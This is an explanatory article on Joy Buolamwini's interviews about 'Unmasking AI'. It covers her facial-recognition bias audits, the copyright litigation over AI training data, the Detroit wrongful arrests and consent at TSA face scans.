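# Joy Buolamwini's interviews about "Unmasking AI", 2023–2024

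## The book, the research behind it and the interviews

Joy Buolamwini is a computer scientist and campaigner who studies how artificial intelligence (AI) systems, especially those that analyse faces, treat different groups of people. In 2016 she founded the Algorithmic Justice League, an organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that uses research and art to draw attention to harm from AI. Her first book, *Unmasking AI*, came out on 31 October 2023. It is part memoir and part explanation of the technology, and she gave many interviews around its release. In them she repeatedly says that AI companies are not held to account, that they should answer for their systems before anyone uses them on people, and that talk of superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything) draws attention away from harm AI already causes.

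In an episode of Brené Brown's podcast *Dare to Lead* titled "Unmasking AI", Buolamwini described growing up in Canada, Ghana, Mississippi and Tennessee, then earning a computer science degree at Georgia Tech. As a student, she programmed tablets to replace paper surveys in a campaign in Ethiopia against trachoma, an infection that can cause blindness. She taught young people in Zambia to build mobile apps during a Fulbright fellowship and studied at Oxford on a Rhodes scholarship. She then went to the MIT Media Lab, where she received her doctorate in 2022. By the time the book was published, she had testified before Congress, appeared in the documentary *Coded Bias* and, in June 2023, joined a round table on AI with President Biden.

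The story Buolamwini tells most often dates from her first period at MIT. For a class called Science Fabrication, in which students had to build something fanciful, she made the Aspire Mirror, an installation that laid a digital mask over the viewer's reflection. She added face-tracking software so that the mask would follow the face. She gives a full account in Fresh Air's *Remembering First Lady Rosalynn Carter* (2023), an archive page named after the other segment of that day's radio programme. She told the host, Tonya Mosley, that the software did not consistently detect her face until she put on a white mask, which she had in her office because it was near Halloween. At the time she wondered whether the lighting or the camera angle was to blame.

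This led to her term "coded gaze", modelled on "male gaze" and "white gaze". It describes how technology reflects the priorities and prejudices of those with the power to shape it, whether or not any programmer meant harm.

Mosley asked Buolamwini about two objections people had raised early on, that the room may have been too dark for the camera and that mathematics has no bias. Buolamwini replied with the history of colour film, which laboratories calibrated against the "Shirley card", a photograph of a white woman. Manufacturers improved the rendering of dark tones after furniture and chocolate companies complained. The example shows how a technical default can follow from a decision about which customers matter, but she needed measurements to explain why one face tracker failed on one face.

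### Gender Shades and the follow-up audit

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is an algorithmic audit, an outside test that compares a system's errors across groups of people. Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who was then at Microsoft Research, tested commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company behind Face++. Each product labelled the face in a photograph as male or female.

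Existing collections of test photographs were poorly suited to the comparison because about 80% of the people in one and 86% in another had lighter skin. The two researchers therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for the high share of women in their parliaments and for the range of skin tones. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type using the Fitzpatrick scale, a medical classification with six types. The researchers counted the three lightest types as "lighter" and the rest as "darker". They ran the tests in April and May 2017 and found the following error rates.

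| Classifier | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A buyer who saw only the overall accuracy, between 87.9% and 93.7%, would not have known that darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the faces but well over half of each product's mistakes. The paper defines the error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which strictly is the share of "female" or "male" labels that were wrong. But its tally of total errors works out only if the rate is the share of people in each group whom the classifier mislabelled, and the abstract uses the figures in that sense.

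The objection about lighting applies here too, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru addressed it by looking at South Africa alone, where the pictures were of consistent quality and the members of parliament had a wide range of skin types. The pattern held there, with Microsoft's product making no mistakes on men or lighter-skinned women but mislabelling 23.8% of darker-skinned women. This is good evidence that poor photographs don't fully explain the errors. The cause is less certain. The researchers allowed that skin colour might be a proxy for face shapes, or ways of presenting as a woman, that were rare in the training data, which the companies had not described.

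The study is also narrower than many descriptions of it suggest. On Fresh Air, Buolamwini distinguished between several things a computer can do with a face. Face detection determines whether a picture contains a face, and this is what failed with the Aspire Mirror. Other software guesses an attribute, such as age or gender. Facial recognition in the technical sense has two forms. Facial verification checks one face against one expected face, as when someone unlocks a phone, while facial identification searches for one face among many, as police do with a photo database.

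*Gender Shades* tested software that guesses gender. It did not test identification, the technology behind the false arrests Buolamwini often cites. Labelling a woman as a man is a different error from confusing her with somebody else. Press accounts often miss this distinction. MIT Technology Review's *Joy Buolamwini*, for example, describes the paper as showing that facial recognition systems often failed to recognise Black and brown faces. The paper leaves detection, verification and identification to future work, but it cites a 2012 study by Klare and colleagues, who found that recognition systems used by American police were less accurate for women, Black people and adults under 30. Buolamwini's authority on false arrests therefore rests partly on other people's measurements and partly on the general argument that software makes more errors on people who are scarce in its training data.

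*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019), a second audit, examined whether publishing such results changes anything. Deborah Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs through the three products again in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from two companies that the first audit had not named. The error rate for darker-skinned women was 31.37% for Amazon's product and 22.50% for that of Kairos, a smaller vendor.

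The contrast suggests that public naming pushed the first three companies to act. It does not prove this, because Amazon and Kairos were not measured in 2017 and may also have been improving. Still, few critics of the industry have a before-and-after result like this, and it explains much of interviewers' deference to Buolamwini.

Her other coinage, "excoded", describes people harmed by AI systems. In her interview with Syed (2023), *‘Unmasking AI’ and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice*, she applied it first to people police arrested after a false face match. She then extended it to workers whose professions AI threatens and to the actor Tom Hanks, whose likeness appeared in an advertisement he had not approved. She said anyone can be excoded. This breadth suits a campaign that wants as many people as possible to feel concerned, but it makes the word hard to use as a measure of harm, since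 a night in a police cell and a fake advertisement count equally.

### The record of the interviews

The interviews were published in very different forms. Fresh Air and Dare to Lead have published transcripts. TIME's *Joy Buolamwini*, which calls the book "upcoming", consists of answers that she sent by email and the magazine condensed. IEEE Spectrum (2024), the magazine of an engineers' association, printed five questions and answers from a longer exchange. Strickland writes in *Why AI should move slow and fix things* that this exchange also took place by email. MIT Technology Review published an article that includes quotations from its interview. Williams (2023) credits the article to the reporter Melissa Heikkilä in *Joy Buolamwini*, the magazine's newsletter of 30 October.

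Most of the broadcasts and podcasts have a recording and a few lines of summary. These include *No One is Immune to AI Harms with Dr. Joy Buolamwini* (2023), an episode of the Center for Humane Technology's podcast Your Undivided Attention, and SuperDataScience's *Unmasking A.I. Injustice, with Dr. Joy Buolamwini*. The public radio broadcasts are KQED's *Dr. Joy Buolamwini on Preserving the Humanity in AI*, WYPR's *Dr. Joy Buolamwini questions technology in "Unmasking AI"* and WBUR's *Do we need an artificial intelligence bill of rights* (2024). MIT News mentions a conversation on The Boston Globe's podcast Say More, which is separate from the newspaper's May 2024 item. A dash in the table marks an unconfirmed detail.

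| Date | Outlet | Interviewer | Form of record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, before publication | TIME | — | Edited Q and A, by email |
| 26 October 2023 | Your Undivided Attention (Center for Humane Technology) | Aza Raskin | Audio only |
| 30 October 2023 (newsletter) | MIT Technology Review | Melissa Heikkilä | Article with quotations |
| 7 November 2023 | Commonwealth Club | Public conversation with Sam Altman | Live event |
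| November 2023 (probable) | Forum (KQED) | — | Audio only |
| 18 November 2023 | The Markup (Syed) | Nabiha Syed | Edited Q and A |
| 27 November 2023 | Midday (WYPR) | Tom Hall | Audio only |
| 28 November 2023 | Fresh Air | Tonya Mosley | Full transcript |
| 3 January 2024 | Here & Now (WBUR) | Scott Tong | Audio only |
| January 2024 (print issue) | IEEE Spectrum | Eliza Strickland | Edited Q and A, by email |
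| May 2024 | The Boston Globe | — | — |
| 2024 | Dare to Lead (Brené Brown) | Brené Brown | Full transcript |
| — | Say More, The Boston Globe (MIT News) | Brian Bergstein | Audio only |
| — | SuperDataScience | — | Audio only |
| — | DataFramed | — | Audio only |

Amy Goodman and Nermeen Shaikh recorded Democracy Now!'s *How AI Is Enabling Racism & Sexism* on 22 June 2023, two days after the meeting with Biden and four months before the book came out. Nobody in the conversation mentions the book, so the interview does not belong in this list, but it is useful for comparing what Buolamwini said before and after publication. The Algorithmic Justice League's press page lists this interview and an earlier one about a wrongful arrest in Detroit. It lists no later appearance on the programme, but it may be incomplete.

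Buolamwini's interviewers challenged her only lightly. Nabiha Syed, then chief executive of The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, introduced her as a "fellow traveler", and Brown said she was obsessed with Buolamwini's work. Mosley raised the objections about lighting and mathematics as things other people used to say, and moved on after Buolamwini answered. Shaikh assumed that AI can only reflect what already exists, and asked how biases get into the systems. She also asked whether Buolamwini saw any benefits in AI, and Buolamwini named medical breakthroughs. None of these interviewers confronted her with a contrary study or asked how common the harms are.

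Eliza Strickland of IEEE Spectrum came closest to a hard question when she asked whether Buolamwini wanted a course reversal on today's popular generative AI tools. Buolamwini replied, without saying yes or no, that Facebook had deleted a billion faceprints around the time of a $650 million legal settlement, and that scrutiny can bring change. The published interview includes no follow-up.

Disagreement is more likely in two of the recordings, the conversation with Altman and the episode of Your Undivided Attention. As chief executive of OpenAI, Altman represents the companies she criticises. She told Syed that she had urged Altman to take artists' rights seriously, but this is only her account. The Center for Humane Technology describes the Your Undivided Attention episode as a challenge to technology leaders who advocate "alignment", the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people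 intend.

Edited texts are reliable evidence of Buolamwini's settled positions. The same phrases appear in several outlets within weeks of each other, including the line that anyone with a face has a place in the conversation about AI, and an email interview gives her time to choose her words. Edited texts are much weaker evidence of how she qualifies a claim or responds under pressure, because an editor may have cut the qualification or the follow-up question.

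Small differences in wording can also matter. Buolamwini told TIME that Microsoft, IBM and Amazon had all "stopped" providing facial recognition to law enforcement after her research. She was more cautious in The Markup, saying that the American companies she had audited had "stepped back" from such sales "in varying capacities". In the headline of the MIT Technology Review article, she says that "AI companies" get a free pass, but the quotation in the article reads "so many companies", and the magazine completed her sentence by adding "away from the harms" in brackets. Even the full transcripts need some caution, because Fresh Air produces its transcripts on a rush deadline and treats the audio as the authoritative record.

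## The claim that AI companies get a free pass

The phrase "free pass" comes from Melissa Heikkilä's article in MIT Technology Review. In the full remark behind the headline, Buolamwini worried that "we" give many companies a free pass, "or we're applauding the innovation while turning our head" from the harms. Her complaint is about the public and its lawmakers as much as the industry. Getting a free pass means facing no consequences for the harm a company does, while applause means that people admire the product and look no further. One can happen without the other, since a company may be criticized for years and still face no consequences.

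She gives her reasons elsewhere in the article and in the other interviews. She argues that companies build their models on data they took without asking, that admiration for the results hides the damage, and that the same companies help write the rules that apply to them.

### Data taken without consent

Buolamwini was particularly concerned about foundation models, the large models on which developers build chatbots, film-making tools and many other products. To train them, companies use software to scrape, or automatically copy, large amounts of material from the internet, including copyrighted work and personal information. Buolamwini called this "data colonialism", done with a "full disregard for consent". She told Heikkilä that she expected companies to scrape her book, poems, voice and even her doctoral dissertation, and that she would speak up if she found her work in a model.

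She also said that whatever is out there for the taking gets "pillaged" if there are no laws, but she gave examples of places that have them. On Democracy Now! she said that Facebook's settlement over faceprints arose from an Illinois statute, the Biometric Information Privacy Act. In a 2019 congressional hearing replayed on Fresh Air, she said that people in the European Union have to opt in before Facebook can use their biometric data, and that the United States could require the same immediately. So she objects that American law seldom requires companies to ask for consent, more than that companies are beyond the reach of the law.

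In June 2023, Buolamwini told Democracy Now! that people at the round table with President Biden had been excited about AI in education, but that the companies behind the models did not share their training data. Workers who labelled the toxic parts of such data had described earning one or two dollars an hour for traumatic work. She concluded that the foundations needed excavating and that "we need a start-over".

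She did not say what that would involve. Taken literally, it would require companies to discard their existing models and train new ones on data whose owners had agreed. By November she was more specific, telling Syed that creative workers should have "the four C's: consent, compensation, control, and credit". She said artists should receive fair pay and decide from the beginning whether and how anyone uses their work. She also wanted investors and startups to adopt "know your data" policies to find out where training data came from. She had a personal stake in this because she had just recorded her first audiobook and joined the Authors Guild and the National Association of Voice Actors.

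A company can meet one of the four C's without meeting the others, for example by paying authors without asking their permission or crediting them without paying. The four C's are therefore more useful than the general demand to start over for judging what the courts later did.

### Applause and the Bloomberg test

On Fresh Air, Buolamwini told Mosley that she had once thought of AI as a mirror of society but now saw "a kaleidoscope of distortion". As an example of harm behind an admired product, she cited a Bloomberg News test of software that makes pictures from written descriptions. Around 30% of American judges are women, she said, but women appeared in no more than 3% of the software's pictures of judges.

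Bloomberg's *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023) supports her position. The reporters tested Stable Diffusion, distributed by the London company Stability AI, because its underlying model was free and open to inspection. They generated 5,100 pictures, 300 for each of 14 jobs (half well paid, half badly paid) and 300 for each of three words connected with crime. Reporters judged by eye whether each person looked like a man or a woman. They measured the average colour of the facial skin and sorted it on the Fitzpatrick scale, which *Gender Shades* had also used. Then they compared the results with American statistics.

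| Request | Stable Diffusion's pictures | Actual figures for the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | About 3% women | 34% women |
| CEO, lawyer | More than 80% lighter skin | More than 80% White |
| Fast-food worker | 70% darker skin | 70% White |
| Social worker | 68% darker skin | 65% White |
| Inmate | More than 80% darker skin | Less than half people of colour |

About nine of the 300 pictures of judges showed women, compared with about 102 if the model had matched the real proportion. Buolamwini's figure for that proportion, 30%, is slightly below Bloomberg's 34%, so she understated the gap. She was also right that the well-paid workers in the pictures mostly did not look like her, since lighter-skinned men were the majority in every well-paid job. But the distortion was uneven. The model came close to the real racial balance for CEOs and lawyers, though this comparison is rough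 because skin tone is not the same as race. "Judge", her example of the worst result for women, was also the only well-paid job with more than one picture of a woman with the darkest skin type.

The kaleidoscope image also suggests that the model itself creates the distortion. Bloomberg's test cannot establish this, because it compared the generated pictures with the American workforce and not with the pictures the model had learned from. Photographs of judges on the internet may already show a far smaller share of women than the courts employ, in which case the model could reflect the internet fairly accurately while misrepresenting the country. Stability AI's spokesperson made a similar argument, saying that all models have biases "representative of the datasets they are trained on". This is a weak defence, because the company chose the dataset and said it had filtered out pornography before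 training, so it can at least check the balance of the remaining pictures.

The example supports the charge of applauding and looking away, because people clearly adopted Stable Diffusion faster than anyone examined it. In the Online Journalism Awards' *Uncovering Bias in Two Leading AI Systems*, the reporters say that more and more institutions were relying on these tools although outsiders had barely tested their safety. When Bloomberg published, customers of the design platform Canva had already made 114 million images with Stable Diffusion, and Canva was still working on a "de-biased" version. The evidence of injury is thinner. Bloomberg's experts warned that police might use such software to draw suspects, but the article describes no case in which they had. The test also covers only one model in 2023, so it cannot show how today's image generators behave.

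### Who writes the rules

Buolamwini told Heikkilä that she saw a real risk of letting technology companies write their own rules, and that the same mistake had allowed biased technology to thrive before. She made a similar argument in a television interview on Bloomberg Technology about the White House's executive order on AI. The Algorithmic Justice League lists the interview under the title "AI Companies Shouldn't Grade Their Own Homework".

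A week after the book came out, Buolamwini discussed this with Sam Altman, the CEO of OpenAI. The Commonwealth Club's *Joy Buolamwini and Sam Altman* (2023) lists Deepa Seetharaman, a technology reporter at The Wall Street Journal, as moderator. The fullest written account is The Stanford Daily's *OpenAI CEO, Algorithmic Justice League founder call for responsible and equitable AI* (2023). On how marginalised communities could influence AI, Altman said the responsibility would fall on "companies like us" to fairly gather views from different countries and social classes. Buolamwini agreed that companies had a role but wanted governments to step in, because "their interest should be the public interest". She thought companies would be more careful if mistakes had consequences for them, and gave the example of software that translates a person's post about their faith and then labels them a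 terrorist.

Altman replied that OpenAI had been calling for regulation, "I think the first and loudest out of any company". This does not really answer her objection, because a company can sincerely ask for regulation and still want to decide what it contains, and a company that asks first is well placed to do so. But Altman was not asking for a free pass. Buolamwini's warning is plausible, but the student newspaper's account does not show her identifying a rule that OpenAI had weakened or written for itself. Some students in the audience were more critical of Altman. One, Emily Tianshi, told The Stanford Daily that he talked as if he had no direct control over the harms that worried him.

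### The companies that stepped back

Some of the best evidence against the claim comes from Buolamwini herself. She told Syed that the American companies she audited had stepped back from selling facial recognition to police. She also said that more than half a dozen cities had restricted police use of it. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI makes a stronger claim in its biography *Dr Joy Buolamwini*, writing that her research "compelled three tech giants to halt sales". Writers disagree on which companies her work affected. Heikkilä names Google, IBM and Microsoft among those that improved their software and backed away from police sales, and the Commonwealth Club names Apple among those whose bias she exposed. Neither of her two audits tested Google or Apple.

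If a graduate student's research could push companies of this size out of a market, they did not have a free pass in that market. But the companies made these decisions themselves and can reverse them, and a halt to sales does not help anyone police have already arrested. The software they stopped selling was also something outsiders could test by feeding it photographs. Outsiders can test a foundation model's output in a similar way, as Bloomberg did, but they cannot check whose work went into the model if the company keeps its training data secret. The kind of pressure that worked for *Gender Shades* can therefore address only part of her later complaint, and creators have had to go to court over the rest.

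### Fair use and the training-data cases

American copyright law allows some copying without permission as fair use. A court weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original. Copying that serves a new purpose, which judges call "transformative", is more likely to qualify. If training a model is fair use, companies did not need the consent that Buolamwini says they disregarded.

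The US Department of Justice sided with the AI companies in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), which it filed on 1 September in the lawsuits against OpenAI by The New York Times and others. The department separates the collection of texts, the training itself and the model's answers to users, and defends only the copying done for training. During training, the developer turns the texts into numbers from which the model learns patterns of vocabulary, syntax and knowledge. The department argues that this use is transformative because a newspaper publishes an article to inform or entertain its readers, while a developer copies it for a different purpose, to build a tool that can translate, edit or write something new.

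The Department of Justice adds an economic argument that is harder for Buolamwini to dismiss. If developers had to pay for licences, perhaps only the largest technology companies could afford them, and much of the money would go to old media companies with big archives. A consent rule might then strengthen the companies she criticises. However, the department takes no position on whether licensing would be feasible, and it acknowledges that publishers already sell developers special access to paywalled and real-time content. EFF, a civil-liberties group, instead defends training by arguing that restrictions on learning from existing works threaten everyone's freedom of expression.

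Fair use is much older than AI and protects critics and scholars as well as companies, so it is misleading to call it a privilege for the industry. But it is a legal doctrine, and Buolamwini's charge was that the practice is unethical. She could accept everything in the government's brief and still reply that the law itself gives companies a free pass. The brief is also awkward for her because she had looked to governments to defend the public interest against the companies, and here the US government supported OpenAI, although its brief is only advice to the court. Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026) describes this as apparently the first time the government had intervened in this wave of lawsuits.

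Judges have ruled differently depending on what the company copied, how it got the copies and what it built. Ross Intelligence, a defunct startup, trained a legal search tool on material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of a case's legal points, in Thomson Reuters's rival database, Westlaw. In February 2025 a federal court in Delaware rejected Ross's fair use defence because, as Ohio State University Libraries explain, the tool was a substitute for the original and the use was not transformative. An appeals court upheld the decision on 29 September 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls this the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

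The reach of the Third Circuit's ruling in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* is uncertain. The judges made a point of saying that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, still treats the reasoning as a warning to chatbot makers. Not all creators welcome the ruling, and Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) considers it a disservice to fair use.

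Developers of large language models did better in two California rulings of June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic could train its models on books it had bought but could not rely on fair use for a library of pirated ones. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another judge ruled for Meta despite taking nearly the opposite view of the law. The law professor Contreras (2026) summarises that opinion as finding that such training is usually not fair use, and attributes Meta's win to the plaintiffs' poor lawyering.

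Anthropic then settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, the largest copyright recovery in American history. The settlement pays about $3,000 for each of some 465,000 books and does not apply to future works, according to an Associated Press report in Dr. Web Domain's *Media Roundup & Statements* (2025). A judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026, The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* reports. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) notes that several appeals followed.

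The settlement is too large to call a free pass, but Anthropic paid it for pirating books, not for training on them without consent. Of the four C's, it provides only compensation, and only for books on the list. It gives authors no say over how companies use the next book they write. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer can buy one copy of a book and train on it without asking the author, who earns no more than from any other sale. The ruling against Ross comes closer to protecting consent, but it concerned a company that used a publisher's material to compete directly with that publisher. A novelist or illustrator would still have to show that a general-purpose model harms the market for their work. In *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, Lachlan Williams (2026) described the basic question as unsettled on 5 November.

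None of these cases settles Buolamwini's complaint about personal information, faces and voices. Copyright in a photograph usually belongs to the photographer, not the person in it. The closest federal response is a proposal in a policy framework. According to the Department of Justice, President Trump has encouraged Congress to consider protecting people against unauthorised digital replicas of themselves. The same framework holds that training on copyrighted material does not in itself break the law.

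## The call for accountability before deployment

Buolamwini argues that companies and public agencies should have to show what an AI system does before they use it on anyone. On Fresh Air she compared AI to "a car with no safety checks, a driver with no license" and roads that nobody has paved. She had heard the comparison at a United Nations meeting from Virginia Dignum, a professor of AI whom the transcript calls "Victoria". A safe car still needs a competent driver and rules of the road, and a well-tested AI system can still do damage if its users lack training or no law limits what they do with it.

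### From training data to redress

Across different interviews, Buolamwini calls on developers to know where their training data came from and to test their systems. In *Dr. Joy Buolamwini wants AI to see everyone*, an episode of the podcast Pioneers of AI, she told the host, Rana el Kaliouby, that product leaders have to test a system on different groups of people before they release it, rather than rely on an overall score.

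She also wants companies to document a model's training data and its performance in various contexts. She told IEEE Spectrum that when she took her audit results to well-known companies, people there often did not know the limitations of their own systems. With good documentation, a company would have to choose between releasing the system with its limits on record and going back to improve it. This is a fairly modest demand, since it leaves the choice with the company and sets no error rate that would rule out a release. She is firmer in a Boston Globe article quoted by MIT News, where she writes that the option to halt a project "must always be on the table".

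Even a careful test can mislead if the system is later used on different people. Buolamwini uses the term "context collapse" for applying a system built for one use to a different one. She told Syed about a Canadian startup that wanted to detect early signs of Alzheimer's disease from a person's voice. It trained its software on Canadians whose first language was English. When it tested the software on native French speakers, the software wrongly flagged some of them as having Alzheimer's. El Kaliouby described a similar problem at Affectiva, her own company, which made software to read facial expressions. Affectiva learned of the problem when a large client in China complained that the software detected no smiles on Chinese customers' faces. The company then found that it had too few Chinese people in its data.

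In *How this programmer and poet thinks we should tackle racially biased AI*, Buolamwini told Popular Science that a medical model trained mainly on men might still be useful for men, and that developers should consider building a separate one for women. She opposes selling one model as suitable for everybody.

Buolamwini wants people to know and agree before a system reads their faces. She calls consent "coercive" when people can refuse in theory but not in practice. Her example on Fresh Air was the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency. Its website described facial recognition as optional, except for people creating a new account. They had to sign up with an outside company, even though its terms said that nobody had to use its service. Anyone who did use it gave up the right to join a class-action lawsuit, and the company did not guarantee that the technology would work.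 In February 2022, after protests, the IRS let people prove their identity in a live video interview instead.

That interview is an example of what Buolamwini calls a human fallback. She wants one to be available for as long as a system is in use, along with a right to refuse the machine. She does not think it is enough for a person to approve the machine's output, and told Syed that "humans in the last-minute loop are tokenistic at best."

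Buolamwini wants more than accountability before deployment, and her last demands concern people whom a system has already harmed. When Syed asked what governments were missing, she named redress, meaning a way to challenge a decision and have the harm remedied. The Algorithmic Justice League was building a platform where people could report harm because, as she told TIME, they had few other places to go. Developers can learn of faults from such reports, but people need a court or a public authority to reverse a decision or order compensation.

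### The false arrests in Detroit

Buolamwini's main example of harm is the Detroit police's 2020 arrest of Robert Williams for a shoplifting offence committed in 2018. The police had used facial identification on a blurry image, and they held him for thirty hours. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the lawsuit alleged that a detective had misled the magistrate by omitting facts from the warrant application, and that the city had no policy on face recognition at the time.

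Williams settled in June 2024. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Case: Williams v. City of Detroit*, Detroit agreed not to arrest anyone solely on the result of a face search. It also agreed to train its officers and to audit every case since February 2017 in which police had used such a search to obtain an arrest warrant. The court can enforce the agreement for four years. MIRS News reports in *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit* that the city paid Williams $300,000.

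By then the same department had arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) describes the case. In January 2023 a man stole a driver's car at gunpoint, and police believed that a woman who had spent time with the driver that day was an accomplice. An officer took stills of the woman from a petrol station's video and requested a face search, which produced 73 candidates. An investigator narrowed these down to Woodruff, but the court record does not explain how. An analyst and a manager confirmed his choice. The driver then picked Woodruff's eight-year-old photograph out of a line-up. A captain approved the warrant request, a prosecutor authorised it and a magistrate signed the warrant.

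Seven people besides the officer had therefore endorsed the identification or the warrant, which supports Buolamwini's low opinion of humans in the loop. Her account of the case is less exact. On Fresh Air she said she knew of nobody eight months pregnant "jacking cars", and blamed reliance on machines over common sense. But police suspected Woodruff of helping the carjacker, not of holding the gun, and the judge found no indication that the officer knew about the pregnancy when requesting the warrant.

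When the officer saw Woodruff in custody, she realised at once that Woodruff was the wrong woman. The officer told her superior, tried to reach the prosecutor's office and, at the hearing that afternoon or evening, told a magistrate. The magistrate replied that only a prosecutor or judge could dismiss the warrant, and set a $100,000 personal bond. Woodruff left at seven in the evening and went to hospital with contractions. The charges stood for another 19 days. At this point, a quick way to correct a known mistake would have helped her, whereas a better test of the software would not.

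Woodruff sued the officer and lost. On 5 August 2025 Judge Judith Levy called the arrest "troubling for many reasons" but ruled that Woodruff's arguments were not viable under current law. The ACLU had argued that the face search made the line-up unreliable. Such a search looks for the people who most resemble the suspect, so a witness who sees one of them among strangers is likely to choose that person. Levy found the ACLU's points about the technology's limitations compelling, but could not rule on the argument because Woodruff's side had declined to adopt it. Woodruff's lawyer told Newsday that he planned to appeal and that Detroit had offered to settle before the ruling.

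Detroit's police have changed the rule that mattered most in Woodruff's case. They now need independent evidence beyond a face match and a line-up to seek an arrest warrant. A ban on arrests based solely on a face match would not have protected her, because the driver had also identified her.

Levy had noted that the Detroit officer would probably have had qualified immunity in any case, which protects officials from being sued for damages unless earlier law gave them fair warning that their conduct was unconstitutional. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky went further than Levy and refused, at least for now, to grant that immunity to a detective accused of relying only on a face match. The man he arrested for cheque fraud, Alain Vizcay Osorio, later showed that he had not been at the bank. The judge wrote that police may not arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated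 conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Osorio's complaint says that the detective's department already had a policy of treating matches only as leads, which would mean the detective ignored it.

It is hard to say how common such arrests are. CBS News, in *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, counts more than a dozen in recent years. Michael Oliver, another of the people Buolamwini names, received $110,000 from Detroit in 2024 (Kamani, 2026, *Case: Oliver v. City of Detroit*). The CBS count is small compared with the number of searches police must have run, but it includes only people who found out that software had pointed to them. The known cases are enough to justify a rule on corroboration, but not to calculate an error rate.

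### Face scans at American airports

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport security in the United States, mostly uses facial verification, which compares a traveller's face with the photograph on their identity document. If the software fails, an officer can check the document by eye, so the immediate harm is much smaller than that of a false arrest. Buolamwini acknowledged to Syed that airports and policing are "vastly different use cases", but she worries that people who get used to the technology at airports will accept it in policing.

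When Buolamwini spoke to Democracy Now! in June 2023, the TSA was piloting face scans at 25 airports. She said the agency planned to move "from pilot to requirement" and that its plans might include sharing face data with other agencies. She called on the government to halt the pilot. By 2025 the TSA planned to expand to 400 airports.

Her central complaint is about consent. She told Fresh Air that the TSA's website described the scans as opt-in, which should mean that an officer asks each traveller first. In practice, officers told people to step up to the camera, so anyone who objected had to know they could refuse and speak up. In 2023, the Algorithmic Justice League launched an online scorecard to ask travellers whether they had given consent, what happened if they tried to opt out and whether the technology worked. Hundreds replied, and Buolamwini told TIME that many had not known they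 could refuse or had felt shamed when they tried.

These replies are good evidence that the problem exists, but they can't show what share of all travellers it affects, because people with a bad experience are more likely to seek out a campaign's website. In a 2025 interview with Debbie Millman on the podcast Design Matters, Buolamwini said campaigners had also found signs turned around or in another language, and signs with the opt-out text in the spot where a retractable barrier attaches. She took the complaints to Alejandro Mayorkas, then Secretary of Homeland Security. One came from a man whose autistic son had been scanned against his will. She said the department had promised that the kiosks would display wording about the right to opt out by spring 2025.

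Clearer wording would meet her demand for notice but do less to relieve the pressure to comply. She told Millman that a traveller at the front of the line may be late, has paid for a ticket and has other people waiting behind. Buolamwini calls conveniences such as a faster queue "shackles", because a traveller saves seconds and gives up valuable face data, though one could reply that many people like a faster queue and lose little by using one. She distinguished the TSA's plans from CLEAR, a private service whose customers choose to enrol their biometrics. She objects mainly to scanning as the default, and officers could address much of that objection by asking "camera or document?"

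### Why she thinks accuracy is not enough

Better software would not resolve Buolamwini's concerns either. She told Pioneers of AI that soon after IBM responded to *Gender Shades* with a better product, a news report said the company had worked with the New York police on tools for searching surveillance video by hair colour and facial hair. She concluded that "accurate systems can be abused". She told Millman that a government with perfect facial identification and enough cameras could follow people to a place of worship, a protest or a lover's home.

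Facial recognition software has become more accurate. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tests it on large collections of photographs. In 2018, Patrick Grother and colleagues at NIST reported that the best program failed to find the right person in 0.2% of searches, compared with 4% in 2014. Their 2019 report on demographic differences gives Buolamwini more support. In one-to-one comparisons, many programs made 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Black and Asian faces as for white ones. But some of the most accurate identification programs showed no measurable gap, so unequal error is not inevitable.

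These results are the best argument for regulating police searches instead of banning them. A search can help find a missing child or a violent suspect, and without it police rely on witnesses, who also make mistakes. Under a rule like Detroit's, police can use a search to find leads but need other evidence before making an arrest.

However, the 0.2% figure measures how often the software misses somebody who is in the database, in tests using mostly good photographs. The search that led to Woodruff used a low-resolution still of a woman in a hat, and nobody knew whether the real suspect was in the database. If she was not, even excellent software could return only lookalikes.

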